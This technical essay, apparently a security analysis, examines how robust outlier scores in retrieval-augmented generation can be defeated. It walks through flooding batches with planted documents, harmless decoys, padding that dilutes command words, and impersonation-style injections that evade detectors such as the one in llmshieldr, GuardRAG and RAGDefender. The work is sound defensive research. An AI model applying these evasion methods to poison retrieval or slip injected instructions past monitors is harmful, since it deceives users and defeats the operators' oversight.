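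Scale estimates have a stricter limit on their breakdown point when values are tied. For an estimate that scales in proportion to the values and doesn't change when they all shift by the same amount, Davies and Gather's 2007 bound is $\lfloor (n - c + 1)/2 \rfloor / n$, where $c$ is the size of the largest group of equal values. Pages with no command words tie at zero. If eight of ten pages contain none and the other two have densities of 1 and 2 per 100 tokens, the bound is 1/10, so no such estimate can withstand even one hostile document.

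The reason is again that two batches are indistinguishable up to a change of scale. The attacker could raise the density of 2 to 100, or lower the density of 1 to 0.02 by placing a single command word in 5,000 tokens. The first batch is exactly fifty times the second:

- eight zeros, 1 and 100
- eight zeros, 0.02 and 2

A proportional estimate must therefore be fifty times larger for the first batch than for the second. The honest batch has only one estimate, so at least one of the two estimates is wrong by a factor of seven or more (the square root of fifty). Replacing the MAD with a cleverer formula can't solve this problem. An operator has to fix a minimum spread in advance or choose a different feature.

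### How far the threshold moves before breakdown

The breakdown point is the contamination fraction at which the error can become unlimited. Below it, the useful measure is the maximum bias, the largest error that a given contamination fraction can cause. The maximum bias can be calculated exactly for a large batch.

Let the honest values follow a standard normal distribution, so that one unit is one honest standard deviation, and put the attacker's share ε of the values far above them. Half of all values must lie below the median $m$, and only honest values do. This gives $(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(m) = 1/2$, where $\Phi(m)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $m$, or

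$$\Phi(m) = \frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Half of all values must also lie within one MAD of the median. Calling the MAD $s$, and again counting only honest values, we get

$$\Phi(m+s) - \Phi(m-s) = \frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With a threshold of 2.5, the highest value that escapes a flag is $m + 2.5 \times 1.4826 \times s$.

When ε = 0.2, the right-hand side of both equations is 1/1.6, or 0.625. The normal distribution has 62.5% of its mass below 0.319, so $m$ is 0.319. Solving the second equation by trial gives 0.933 for $s$, since 89.5% of the distribution lies below 1.252 and 27.0% lies below −0.614, a difference of 62.5%. The limit is 0.319 + 3.7065 × 0.933, or about 3.8.

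| Contamination fraction ε | Median $m$ | MAD $s$ | Rescaled MAD | Highest unflagged value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 1.14 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 1.38 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 1.24 | 1.84 | 5.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.88 | 8.2 |

All of the attacker's documents can sit exactly at the limit. The derivation requires them to be more than one MAD from the median, and the limit is 3.7 MADs away, so placing them there doesn't change $m$ or $s$. Each one helps raise the threshold that all of them have to stay within.

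If honest pages average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 20, the usual threshold of 2.5 lets through pages of up to 350 tokens without an attack, 403 at ε = 0.3 and 463 at ε = 0.4. Raising the threshold to 3.5 doesn't prevent this growth, since the limit then rises from 3.5 standard deviations to 11.0 at ε = 0.4. The limit is finite for any ε below one half, but with a threshold of 2.5 it is already about 17 standard deviations at ε = 0.49.

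Most of the drift comes from the MAD. At ε = 0.4 the median has moved by about one standard deviation, while the rescaled MAD has almost tripled. Rousseeuw notes that the median already has the smallest maximum bias of any shift-equivariant estimate, so replacing it with another such estimate of the centre wouldn't help.

These figures assume a large batch, but small batches behave similarly. In the earlier batch of six honest pages and one payload document, the payload could be up to 384 tokens long. If the attacker adds two more documents of the same length, each of the three can be up to 431 tokens long.

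### Masking and swamping

Statisticians call it masking when outliers escape detection by distorting the estimates, and swamping when the distortion makes a rule flag regular values. The 1,200-token page in the earlier batch of seven masks itself if the rule uses the mean and standard deviation, because its ordinary z-score is only 2.26.

A detector flags documents, so the breakdown point of its flagging rule matters more than that of the estimates the rule uses. *The identification of multiple outliers* (Davies and Gather, 1993) extends the idea of breakdown to outlier rules. It defines an outlier as any value, whatever its source, in a region where observations would rarely fall under the model for the good data.

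Schultze and Pawlitschko, in *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures*, use slightly altered versions of their two definitions:

- The masking breakdown point is the smallest share of outliers that can make a rule miss an arbitrarily large outlier.
- The swamping breakdown point is the smallest share of outliers that can make a rule treat a regular value as an arbitrarily large outlier.

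The breakdown point of a rule can differ from that of its estimates. One document can move the mean without limit, but one document can't hide from an ordinary z-score in a large batch. To hide, the attacker needs several documents at the same distant value. As that value grows, their common z-score approaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

in a large batch. This is below 2.5 when ε is above 13.8%, and below 3.5 when ε is above 7.5%. At these shares the attacker's documents can have any length at all. The median and the MAD raise the required share to one half, which is a real improvement.

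Schultze and Pawlitschko prove comparable results for exponential data, a model for skewed positive values such as lifetimes. They study rules that test the most extreme value, remove it if it fails, and repeat. Three versions that use robust scale estimates have a masking breakdown point of one half. A fourth version uses the mean, and its masking breakdown point falls towards zero as the sample grows, because the threshold must keep rising to hold the false-alarm rate constant. All four versions have a swamping breakdown point of at least one half.

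That last result doesn't protect a retrieval system from an attacker who copies an honest page's length, because the definition of swamping breakdown counts only planted values that are themselves outliers. For example, a batch of eight might contain five honest pages of 280, 290, 310, 320 and 340 tokens and three attacker documents of 310 tokens each. The median is 310, the MAD is 5 and the rescaled MAD is 7.4. With a threshold of 2.5, a rule that flags both short and long pages removes every page more than 18.5 tokens from the median, which is three of the five honest pages and none of the attacker's. The attacker's share of the batch rises from three of eight documents to three of five.

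Two rules with the same breakdown point can still differ in how large an outlier they miss. Davies and Gather found that robust rules and outward testing, which starts from the central values and works towards the extremes, both achieve the highest possible breakdown points. They also found that the robust rules do better in the worst case, meaning that the largest outlier they can miss below the breakdown point is smaller. The last column of the threshold table gives the size of this outlier for the median and the MAD.

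For exponential data, Schultze and Pawlitschko got the best results by using a multiple of the median as the scale estimate, so the threshold rises in proportion to the median. An attacker can raise the threshold by a factor of 1.4 at ε = 0.2 and 2.6 at ε = 0.4, compared with 1.5 and 3.3 for the normal case above. The threshold rises less because the rule assumes more about the honest values. An exponential distribution has only one unknown parameter, so the rule doesn't need a separate estimate of spread. If page lengths don't follow that distribution, the rule's false-alarm rate will be wrong. *The Masking Breakdown Point of Multivariate Outlier Identification Rules* (Becker and Gather, 1997) examines masking when a rule uses several features at once.

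### The guarantee as a number of tokens

The proofs give a bound that holds for any batch size and any distribution. Let $a$ and $b$ be the smallest and largest honest values in the batch. As long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the documents, the median is at most $b$. More than half of the documents are honest, and each of these is within $b - a$ of the median, so the MAD is at most $b - a$. With a threshold of 2.5, the rule therefore flags every value above

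$$b + 3.7065\,(b - a)$$

provided the MAD isn't zero. If the honest pages have between 280 and 340 tokens, no page above 562 tokens can escape. The attacker can reach this limit. Six honest pages of 280, 290, 300, 310, 320 and 340 tokens and five attacker pages of 562 tokens have a median of 340 and a MAD of 60, and the rule flags none of them.

The bound limits the error of the estimates and the size of the largest unflagged value, but not what an unflagged document can do once the model reads it. A page of ordinary length has enough room for an attacker's instruction.

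A bound on command words relates more closely to the danger, but it is still loose. In the encyclopedia example, honest passages had between zero and two command words per 100 tokens, and a passage with nine stood out. The bound for that range is 9.4. If the attacker supplies five passages with nine command words per 100 tokens and the batch contains six honest ones, the median can be as high as 2 and the MAD can also be 2. Each of the five hostile passages then scores 2.36 and reaches the model unflagged.

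## Flooding: when attacker documents fill the batch

An attacker who controls half of the scored documents can move the median and the MAD at will, and one who controls 40% can hide very unusual documents. Few attackers could fill half of a corpus of millions, but their documents can make up half of a retrieved batch.

### Corpus share and batch share

If $m$ of the $k$ documents retrieved for a query are the attacker's, the contamination fraction is $m/k$, regardless of corpus size. This fraction can be far larger than the attacker's share of the corpus, because the attacker writes every document for one question, while almost all honest documents are about something else.

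Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured this concentration. They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three collections, chose a wrong answer for each question, and planted five texts per question. Each text had one part that made it rank well for the question and another that stated the wrong answer. The system retrieved five texts per question, so the planted texts could fill the whole batch. The table gives the results for an attacker who could neither read the corpus nor query the retriever.

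| Corpus | Honest texts | Corpus share of five planted texts | Average batch share | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 0.00019% | 96% | 510,000 times |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 0.000096% | 100% | 1.0 million times |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.000057% | 89% | 1.6 million times |
| Full Wikipedia, with the Natural Questions queries | 21,015,324 | 0.000024% | 95% | 4.0 million times |

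A larger corpus gives little protection. The Wikipedia corpus is almost eight times the size of the Natural Questions corpus, yet the attacker's share of the batch for the same questions was only one percentage point lower, because texts on other subjects don't rank high enough to take any of the five places.

Flooding also makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer, whether or not the system scores outliers. When Zou and colleagues varied the number of planted texts in a batch of five, one was enough to produce the wrong answer for 44% to 54% of questions, depending on the collection. Three produced it for 78% to 84%, and five for 99% or more. Three planted texts are also enough to break down the median, so a flood large enough to mislead the model is often large enough to disable the score.

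The generator in those tests was PaLM 2, which Google has since retired. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack on Natural Questions with ten newer models and found success rates between 54% and 76%. A better model may resist the false claim, but the outlier score is just as vulnerable because the attacker's share of the batch doesn't depend on the generator.

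The attacker's share of the batch depends on how many honest documents answer the question. Zhang and colleagues expanded their collections with more texts containing the correct answers, first a moderate number and then a large one. On Natural Questions, the attacker's average share of the batch fell from 96% to 48% and then to 19%. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3%. In the original collection, most questions had only one correct text among the top five. Flooding is therefore easiest on obscure questions, which attackers will choose if they can pick their target.

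Retrieving more documents also reduces the attacker's share of the batch. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts instead of five, the five planted ones made up about 10% of the batch, which is mild contamination for an outlier score. The attack still produced the wrong answer for 41% of HotpotQA questions, and its success rose again when they planted more texts. An attacker can restore a share of one half by planting 25 texts, which is more work but feasible with a language model to write them.

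### A batch of ten with one to six hostile documents

llmshieldr measures length in characters and uses a threshold of 2.5. Take a batch of ten under the same settings, with nine honest documents of 400, 450, 480, 500, 510, 520, 540, 560 and 610 characters. The tenth is a payload document of 1,000 characters. The median is 515 and the MAD is 40, or 59.3 after rescaling. The payload document is 485 characters above the median, so it scores 8.2, and the rule flags it. The longest document that could escape has 663 characters.

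Each additional attacker document replaces an honest one. In the table below, every attacker document is 1,000 characters long, and the second column shows which honest document each new one replaces.

| Attacker documents | Newly displaced | Median | MAD | Attacker's score | Longest unflagged document |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | – | 515 | 40 | 8.2 | 663 |
| 2 | 500 | 530 | 65 | 4.9 | 771 |
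| 3 | 510 | 550 | 85 | 3.6 | 865 |
| 4 | 540 | 585 | 160 | 1.75 | 1,178 |
| 5 | 520 | 805 | 195 | 0.67 | no limit |
| 6 | 480 | 1,000 | 0 | – | – |

Four documents are enough to get past the rule, one fewer than it takes to break down either estimate. The limit of 1,178 characters is about 11 standard deviations above the honest average, compared with 8.2 in the threshold-drift table for a large batch at the same contamination fraction.

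The attacker needs some luck, because the retriever's ranking decides which three of the nine honest documents drop out. The four attacker documents escape in 47 of the 84 possible cases. If the three shortest drop out, for example, the remaining honest lengths lie closer together, and the attacker's documents score 3.5. With only three attacker documents in this batch, the rule flags them whichever two honest ones they displace.

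Only one of the four documents has to be hostile. The other three can be accurate, harmless articles on the topic, written only to be retrieved and to be long. As long as each of these decoys has at least 770 characters, the median and the MAD stay the same as in the row for four, and the payload document can still have up to 1,178 characters. A rule that searches for suspicious phrases would not flag the decoys.

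With five attacker documents, the median lies halfway between the longest honest document and the attacker's length. Six documents are then equally far from the median, and that distance is the MAD. The attacker's documents therefore score 0.6745 however long they are, as in a batch of two.

With six, the median is 1,000 and the MAD is zero. Only the four honest documents differ from the median, and all of them are shorter. What happens next depends on the direction of the rule and on the program's treatment of a zero MAD:

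- A one-sided rule, which flags only unusually long documents, flags nothing. All ten documents reach the model.
- A two-sided rule that divides by a tiny constant flags the four honest documents. If the program removes them, the attacker's share of the batch rises from 60% to 100%.

The attacker doesn't need a MAD of zero. If the attacker's six documents have 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 characters, the median is 985 and the MAD is 40. The honest documents then score between −6.3 and −9.9, so a two-sided rule removes all of them. The attacker's documents all score below 0.8.

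In tests by Zou and colleagues, attacks succeeded for about four in five questions when the attacker planted three of five texts, and for almost all questions when the attacker planted all five. A one-sided rule that fails at least leaves the honest evidence in the prompt, but it cannot catch an unusually short hostile document, so an operator has to decide which loss is worse. A reasonable compromise is to let a high score remove a document and a low score only raise an alert.

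Flooding can also defeat detectors that use features other than length. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) found in experiments on HotpotQA and Natural Questions that detectors based on retrieval scores can fail when planted passages dominate the retrieved text.

### A score for how often a document is retrieved

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Cisco that applies the median and the MAD to a whole corpus. The scanner mainly measures how often the retriever returns each document. Researchers call a document a hub if it turns up in the results for a great many unrelated queries. Hubs occur naturally when embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but an attacker can also construct one. In earlier work that the paper cites, a single planted hub was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

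The scanner works in four steps:

1. It samples 10,000 queries, half of them from random documents in the corpus and half from the centres of clusters of documents.
2. It retrieves the 20 nearest documents for each query.
3. It counts how often each document appears, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches.
4. It converts each document's rate into a robust z-score.

Other detectors check, for example, whether the queries that retrieve a document come from many unrelated topics. The scanner adds up the weighted scores, and a reviewer reads the highest-scoring documents.

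Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items, Food-101 and MS-COCO. In each collection, nine of the ten hubs were among the ten highest-scoring items, and all ten were in the top twenty. In FiQA, a collection of financial texts, the five planted hubs were the five highest-scoring items. These results used the full set of detectors, but on Food-101 the score based on the median and the MAD found eight of the ten hubs by itself within the same review budget of 0.2%.

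The method used to create the hubs did not account for the detector, and Habler and colleagues list attackers who adapt to it as future work. Flooding a single question is also a different threat from the one the scanner addresses. When Zou and colleagues checked 1,000 questions that their attacker had not targeted, planted texts appeared in the results for only 0.3% of them. Because such texts are rarely retrieved overall, a score based on retrieval frequency would probably rank them among ordinary documents, even when they fill the whole batch for their target question.

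To estimate false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs. The 99.9th percentile of the combined score was 5.0, and nothing they reviewed scored above 10. The planted hubs in the earlier collections had scored between 13 and 17, so the team suggests investigating anything above 10.

This gap may be less informative than it looks. If the scan used 10,000 queries like the others, its results had only 200,000 places, so at least 800,000 of the million passages never appeared. The median and the MAD of the retrieval rate are then both zero, and the program's rule for that case sets the scale of the scores. In a collection of 5,000, the average document fills 40 places, and the MAD can set the scale as usual. A score of 10 may therefore not mean the same thing in the two settings. Planting hubs among the million passages would be a more direct test.

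### Why detection gets worse as contamination rises

Habler and colleagues also varied the attacker's share of the corpus from 0.1% to 30%, and used only the retrieval-frequency score. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted item scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Collection | Up to 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
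|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MS-COCO (images) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Food-101 (images) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| FiQA (finance) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| PubMed (medicine) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| CodeSearchNet (program code) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

They attribute the decline to planted items that "shift the distribution baseline". A shifted median and an inflated MAD would explain why fewer items pass a fixed threshold, but they can't explain a fall in the AUC. The robust z-score uses the same median and MAD for every document, so a document with a higher retrieval rate always has a higher score, as long as the MAD isn't zero. The AUC depends only on this order, so it must be the same for the robust z-scores as for the raw retrieval rates.

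In the batch of ten, the score also falls, from 8.2 with one attacker document to 1.75 with four. The attacker's documents are longer than every honest one in both cases, so the ranking is still perfect (an AUC of 1), but the threshold fails.

The decline in the AUC must come from the raw rates themselves. As the attacker's share grows, more planted items are retrieved no more often than honest ones. Part of the reason is that hubs compete with each other. Each query has only 20 places, so in a collection of 5,000 documents the average document appears in the results for 0.4% of queries. If the attacker's items fill every place, their average rate is

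$$\frac{20}{5{,}000\,\varepsilon}$$

The average planted item can have a retrieval rate of at most 20% when the contamination fraction ε is 2%, 4% when ε is 10%, and 1.3% when ε is 30%. Habler and colleagues give typical rates of 2% to 5% for normal documents and 20% to 50% or more for hubs. So when ε is 10%, the average planted item can't be retrieved more often than some normal documents are.

Competition lowers the average, but it doesn't force planted items and honest documents to overlap. If the planted items shared the places evenly, each would still appear more often than the honest documents they had crowded out. An AUC of 0.62 requires that many planted items hardly ever appear, perhaps because a few successful ones take most of the places. This apparently didn't happen in MS-COCO, even at 30%. The MS-COCO result is also hard to reconcile with a shifted baseline, since the attacker's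 share was the same as in CodeSearchNet. Plotting the raw rates for both collections would show whether this explanation is right.

The choice of estimator matters less here than Cisco suggests, because the mean and standard deviation would put the documents in exactly the same order as the median and MAD. In a blog post announcing the scanner, Chang, Habler and Narajala explain that they use the median and MAD because extreme outliers skew the mean and variance when an index is heavily poisoned. That skew changes the scores, so the estimator matters when the operator sets a fixed threshold such as 10, or when the program adds the score to those of other detectors. It makes no difference if a reviewer reads the top 0.2% of documents by this score alone.

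The scanner ranks documents and, by default, labels the top 1% high risk and the next 1% medium risk, even in a clean corpus. If 10% of the corpus is hostile, those labels can cover at most a fifth of the hostile documents.

Habler and colleagues consider it unlikely that attacker documents would make up 10% to 30% of a corpus, because an operator who monitors additions would notice them. This is reasonable for a corpus, but in a batch of ten, a single document is a 10% share, and PoisonedRAG routinely achieves shares of 30% or more.

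### Choosing what to compare a document with

The population used for comparison determines both how much of it an attacker can fill and which attacks stand out. Habler and colleagues showed the second effect in a test on a collection containing ten hostile hubs, each designed to dominate a single topic, and fifteen harmless hubs retrieved for queries of all kinds. When they scanned over all queries, harmless hubs had the ten highest scores, so the scan found none of the hostile ones. When they restricted the queries to the targeted topic, the scan found all ten hostile hubs.

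The first scan nearly succeeded. Its AUC was 0.995, so in a collection of 5,000 documents, about 25 benign ones rank above the average malicious hub. A reviewer with time to check 40 documents instead of ten would probably have found most of the hubs.

The topic-level scan gave a perfect result, but a defender doesn't know in advance which topic an attacker has chosen. Scanning all 101 Food-101 categories and reviewing ten items per scan would mean up to 1,010 reviews in a collection of 5,010 items. An operator would more likely scan only sensitive topics, such as medical or financial advice.

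A similar choice arises for features such as length. Suppose the retriever returns ten documents, five of which are the attacker's. The operator could compare each one with a larger group:

| Comparison population | Documents | Share of five attacker documents |
|---|---:|---:|
| The batch | 10 | 50% |
| The 50 best matches for the query | 50 | 10% |
| All documents on the topic | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| The whole corpus | 1,000,000 | 0.0005% |

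A defender can score 50 documents and pass only ten to the model. The scoring takes little compute when the feature is a character count. To make up 40% of the scored batch, the attacker then needs 20 documents instead of four, although each only has to rank among the top 50. The prompt doesn't get longer, as it did when Zou and colleagues gave the model all 50 texts.

Scoring against a larger population gives a less precise baseline for honest documents. For example, the top 10 results for a query might be short answers to common questions, while results 11 to 50 are chapters of a manual. The median and the MAD would then mostly reflect the chapters, so a payload document several times longer than a normal answer could pass. Scoring against the whole corpus is worse, because the score no longer adjusts to the kind of document that a query returns.

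An operator can also score each document against both the batch and the corpus and flag it if either score exceeds its limit. Flooding the batch then raises only the batch limit. Using two scores causes more false alarms, because either score can flag a harmless document.

### The traces a flood leaves

Flooding has a drawback for the attacker, because documents written to be retrieved for the same query and support the same false claim tend to resemble each other. A defender can therefore flag documents for being too similar to their neighbours, whereas an outlier score flags them for being too different.

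The simplest check removes exact copies. Zou and colleagues tried this, and the attack's success rate did not change on any of their three collections, because a language model had written each planted text separately and no two were identical.

Comparing embeddings can also catch texts that are similar but not identical. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats two documents as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity is 0.98 or more, and keeps only the one that ranks higher. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.) If the four 1,000-character documents in the earlier batch were near-duplicates, this step would leave one of them and six honest documents. The remaining 1,000-character document would score 4.6, and the length rule would flag it again. It therefore makes sense to remove duplicates before computing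 the median.

GuardRAG then groups the remaining documents by similarity and deletes one group, favouring groups that are large, tightly packed and close to the question. Jiao and colleagues justify this with a test of three attacks, in which the planted documents were closer to each other than to the honest ones for 896 of 900 queries. With five planted documents per question and ten documents retrieved, GuardRAG removed between 87% and 100% of the retrieved planted documents, depending on the attack and the collection. It also removed up to 10% of the honest ones.

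The method deletes at most one group of documents, and never a group of fewer than three. The minimum size protects legitimate documents that resemble each other, such as copies of the same news agency report on several websites. Two planted documents that pass the duplicate check therefore remain unless the program groups them with others. If an attacker plants two dissimilar groups of three, at least one group should remain.

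RAGDefender goes further and allows for the possibility that most of the batch is hostile. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, designed it to run without any extra calls to a language model. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. It sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters.
2. It picks out the five most distinctive terms in the batch and counts the passages that contain more than half of them. If these passages are a majority, it assumes that the larger cluster is the attacker's. Otherwise it assumes that the smaller one is.
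3. It takes the size of that cluster as its estimate of the number of hostile passages, $N_{adv}$.
4. It finds the most similar pairs of passages in the batch and removes the $N_{adv}$ passages that figure most strongly in them.

When half the values are hostile, an estimate based only on the values' positions cannot distinguish the hostile half from the honest half. RAGDefender avoids this limit by also assuming that hostile passages resemble each other more than honest ones do. In MS MARCO, Kim and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among hostile passages and 0.309 among honest ones.

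In tests on Natural Questions with 20 hostile passages and 5 honest ones, RAGDefender cut the attack's success rate against Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. It detected 94% of the hostile passages and estimated their number at 21.4 on average. If it removed that many, about 19 were hostile and two or three were honest, which leaves fewer than four passages, about one of them hostile. The attacker's share would fall from 80% to about a third, but roughly half of the honest passages would be lost.

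Kim and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the defence works. These tests used MS MARCO with two hostile passages for every honest one:

| Attacker's adaptation | Attack success with RAGDefender |
|---|---:|
| Makes the passages less similar to each other | 15% |
| Manipulates the passages' relationships in embedding space | 5% |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 12% |
| Paraphrases with different sentence structures | 8% |
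| Combines several methods | 13% |

Without adaptation, the attack succeeded for between 4% and 10% of questions at this ratio, depending on the generator. Adaptation raised the success rate slightly, but the defence still worked. In a further test on Natural Questions, the attacker planted several groups of passages, each supporting a different wrong answer, at ten times the number of honest passages. The success rate was 18%, compared with 99% without a defence. The defence plausibly works here because the attacker's passages must all match the same question, which limits how different they can be.

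It is not certain what the detector responded to in these tests. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a review of 21 evaluations of such defences, points out that the passages planted against RAGDefender began with the question itself, and that Kim and colleagues ran no comparison without this prefix. A shared opening makes passages more alike, so some of the 0.976 similarity may come from the prefix rather than the false claims.

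Dropping the prefix often reduces the share of the batch that an attacker's documents fill. When Zou and colleagues planted only the part of each text that states the wrong answer, that share fell from 96% to 48% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 36% on MS MARCO, but stayed at 99% on HotpotQA. Attackers can therefore remove this cue with almost no loss of batch share for some kinds of questions, and RAGDefender most needs testing on those.

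Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no proof that hostile passages always form dense clusters, and that performance can be inconsistent when the system retrieves more than ten passages. In one HotpotQA test, the attack's success rate rose from 8% with equal numbers of hostile and honest passages to 82% when hostile passages outnumbered honest ones 100 to 1. They consider stronger adaptive attacks an open problem.

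Decoys are one such attack. The planted passages in the adaptive tests were meant to promote wrong answers, so they had something in common. In the batch of ten, three of the four attacker documents are decoys that only have to be long and relevant. They can cover different aspects of the topic, make true statements and differ from each other as much as honest documents do. Neither GuardRAG nor RAGDefender would then have a distinctive cluster to find, and the payload document would still pass the length rule.

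This weakness matters more for injected instructions than for false claims. A false claim is more persuasive when repeated, so the attacker wants every planted document to repeat it, and clustering detects that repetition. An instruction can work from a single document, so the attacker can use the other planted documents as decoys.

Some attacks on factual answers also avoid repetition. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes one that plants a single document per question, so there is no flood or cluster. Without a flood to inflate the MAD, a 1,000-character document would score 8.2 in the original batch. For the document to pass, its features must fall within the honest range.

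## Padding and dilution: lowering the payload document's score

An attacker with a single payload document has to bring every measured feature into the range typical of benign documents. Padding lowers the density of command words, but it also makes the document longer, and llmshieldr scores length too.

### Density against length

A document with $w$ listed words in $T$ tokens has a density of

$$d = \frac{100\,w}{T}$$

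To stay at or below a density limit $D$, the document needs at least $100w/D$ tokens. To stay within a length limit of $L$ tokens, it can have at most $L$. Both are possible only if

$$w \le \frac{D\,L}{100}$$

The density limit is 0.8 if most documents in a batch contain no listed words and the program sets a minimum of 0.32 for the rescaled MAD. A payload document with two listed words then needs 250 tokens, or about 1,000 characters at four characters per token. The table applies this calculation to the earlier batch of ten, where the length limit depends on how many documents the attacker holds.

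| Attacker documents | Longest unflagged document | In tokens | Most listed words it can hold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 663 characters | 166 | 1 |
| 2 | 771 characters | 193 | 1 |
| 3 | 865 characters | 216 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,178 characters | 295 | 2 |
| 5 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The attacker can't fit two listed words when the batch has one document, but the padded document passes both checks when the batch has four. Each check is weak alone, because enough padding defeats any density limit above zero, and a short document can be full of command words without breaking a length limit. Together they cap the number of listed words, but the cap is loose. A payload with one listed word needs only 500 characters, less than the median length of the honest documents.

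Padding fails if most documents in the batch contain no listed words and the program divides by a tiny constant, because one listed word is then enough to flag a document of any length.

### Good words and blended packets

Spammers have long used padding to get past email filters. Lowd and Meek tested it on two kinds of filter in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). Both add up a weight for each word in a message, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail, and block the message if the total is too high. A spammer can therefore get a message through by adding "good" words.

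Using only public word counts, an attacker had to add 112 words to a message to get half of the blocked spam past one filter, and 149 to do the same with the other. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones got through needed only 29 words for the first filter and 9 for the second, but finding those words took more than 60,000 tests. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them.

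The only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. With the best word lists added to spam, one filter blocked 87% less of it and the other over 99% less. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. Retraining uses labels to train a spam filter to treat padded messages as spam. A population-relative score also updates its baseline, with every query, but it has no labels, so it counts padded documents as part of what is normal.

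Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), worked out how much padding an attacker needs. Their target was PAYL, a detector that flags network packets whose byte frequencies differ from those of normal traffic. If $\hat f(x)$ is the frequency of byte $x$ in the attack and $f(x)$ its normal frequency, the shortest padded attack that matches the normal profile exactly is longer than the original by a factor of

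$$\delta = \max_x \frac{\hat f(x)}{f(x)}$$

The most overused byte determines how long the padded document must be, because padding can only dilute that byte. The same rule gives the 250 tokens above. A 25-token instruction with two listed words has a density of 8 per 100 tokens, ten times the limit of 0.8, so the document must be ten times as long as the instruction.

Fogla and colleagues also warned that padding must not make an attack abnormally large, since a simple size check would then catch it. PAYL checks packet length, so they chose lengths that were common in real traffic and divided the attack among several packets. An attacker who plants documents can likewise choose common document lengths and divide the payload among several documents.

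### Words that are not on the list

Padding is often unnecessary. If an instruction contains none of the five listed words, $w$ is zero, so the density is zero at any length.

Ordinary attack texts already contain few or none of llmshieldr's five words. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested six handwritten injections on language models that review papers, screen job applicants, review code and summarise email. In the paper-review versions, four of the six texts contain none of the five words, and the other two contain one each. The most successful text, which impersonates someone in authority, contains none. A search for known injection phrases might still catch some of these texts, but the density score would not.

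The length check still has some value here. The impersonation text is about 760 characters long, so the check would flag it in the batch of ten if the attacker held only one document. If the attacker held three, the limit would be 865 characters and the text would pass. Shorter texts can be much weaker. Against GPT-4.1, a plain instruction never succeeded in the email task, while the impersonation text succeeded 68% of the time. An attacker could probably shorten the impersonation text, though, since nobody wrote it to fit a length limit.

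An operator could add more words to the list, but the obvious additions, such as "must", "should" and "now", are also common in benign documents. Adding them would raise the median density and its spread, and therefore the limit that the payload has to stay under.

### What padding costs the attacker

Padding is a viable tactic because a model can still follow an instruction surrounded by ordinary text. Liu and colleagues tested this with documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, far more padding than the batch of ten requires. With the impersonation text, GPT-5.6 produced the attacker's desired result in 61% of tests, averaged over the four tasks, compared with 8% without any injection. The rate for current systems is probably lower, since the earlier comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed that OpenAI's newer models resist injection better.

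Liu and colleagues ran the clearest test of length. They kept the attack and the model fixed and varied only the amount of legitimate text from the same paper.

| Honest text around the injection | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

The undefended model, Llama 3.1 8B, followed the injection at every text length. The defences, PromptLocate and MetaSecAlign 8B, failed as the text grew longer. PromptLocate finds and removes injected passages, and MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of the same Llama model trained to resist injections. MetaSecAlign 8B resisted every injection in the abstracts, so a test on abstracts alone would have missed its failures on longer text.

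Position mattered little as long as the attacker avoided the beginning of the document. In code review, the attack succeeded 53% of the time at the front, 85% in the middle and 87% at the end. It always succeeded in résumé screening.

Detectors that read a whole document at once also lose accuracy as the document gets longer. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tests for "long-context guardrail failure" in 15 models that classify text as safe or unsafe.

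Chen and colleagues hid short harmful texts in neutral Wikipedia passages. On average, the models they tested caught 73% of the texts in inputs of 256 words, 61% at 1,024 words and 23% at 32,768 words. These models look for harmful content in general, not specifically injections, but the cause of the decline applies to injections too.

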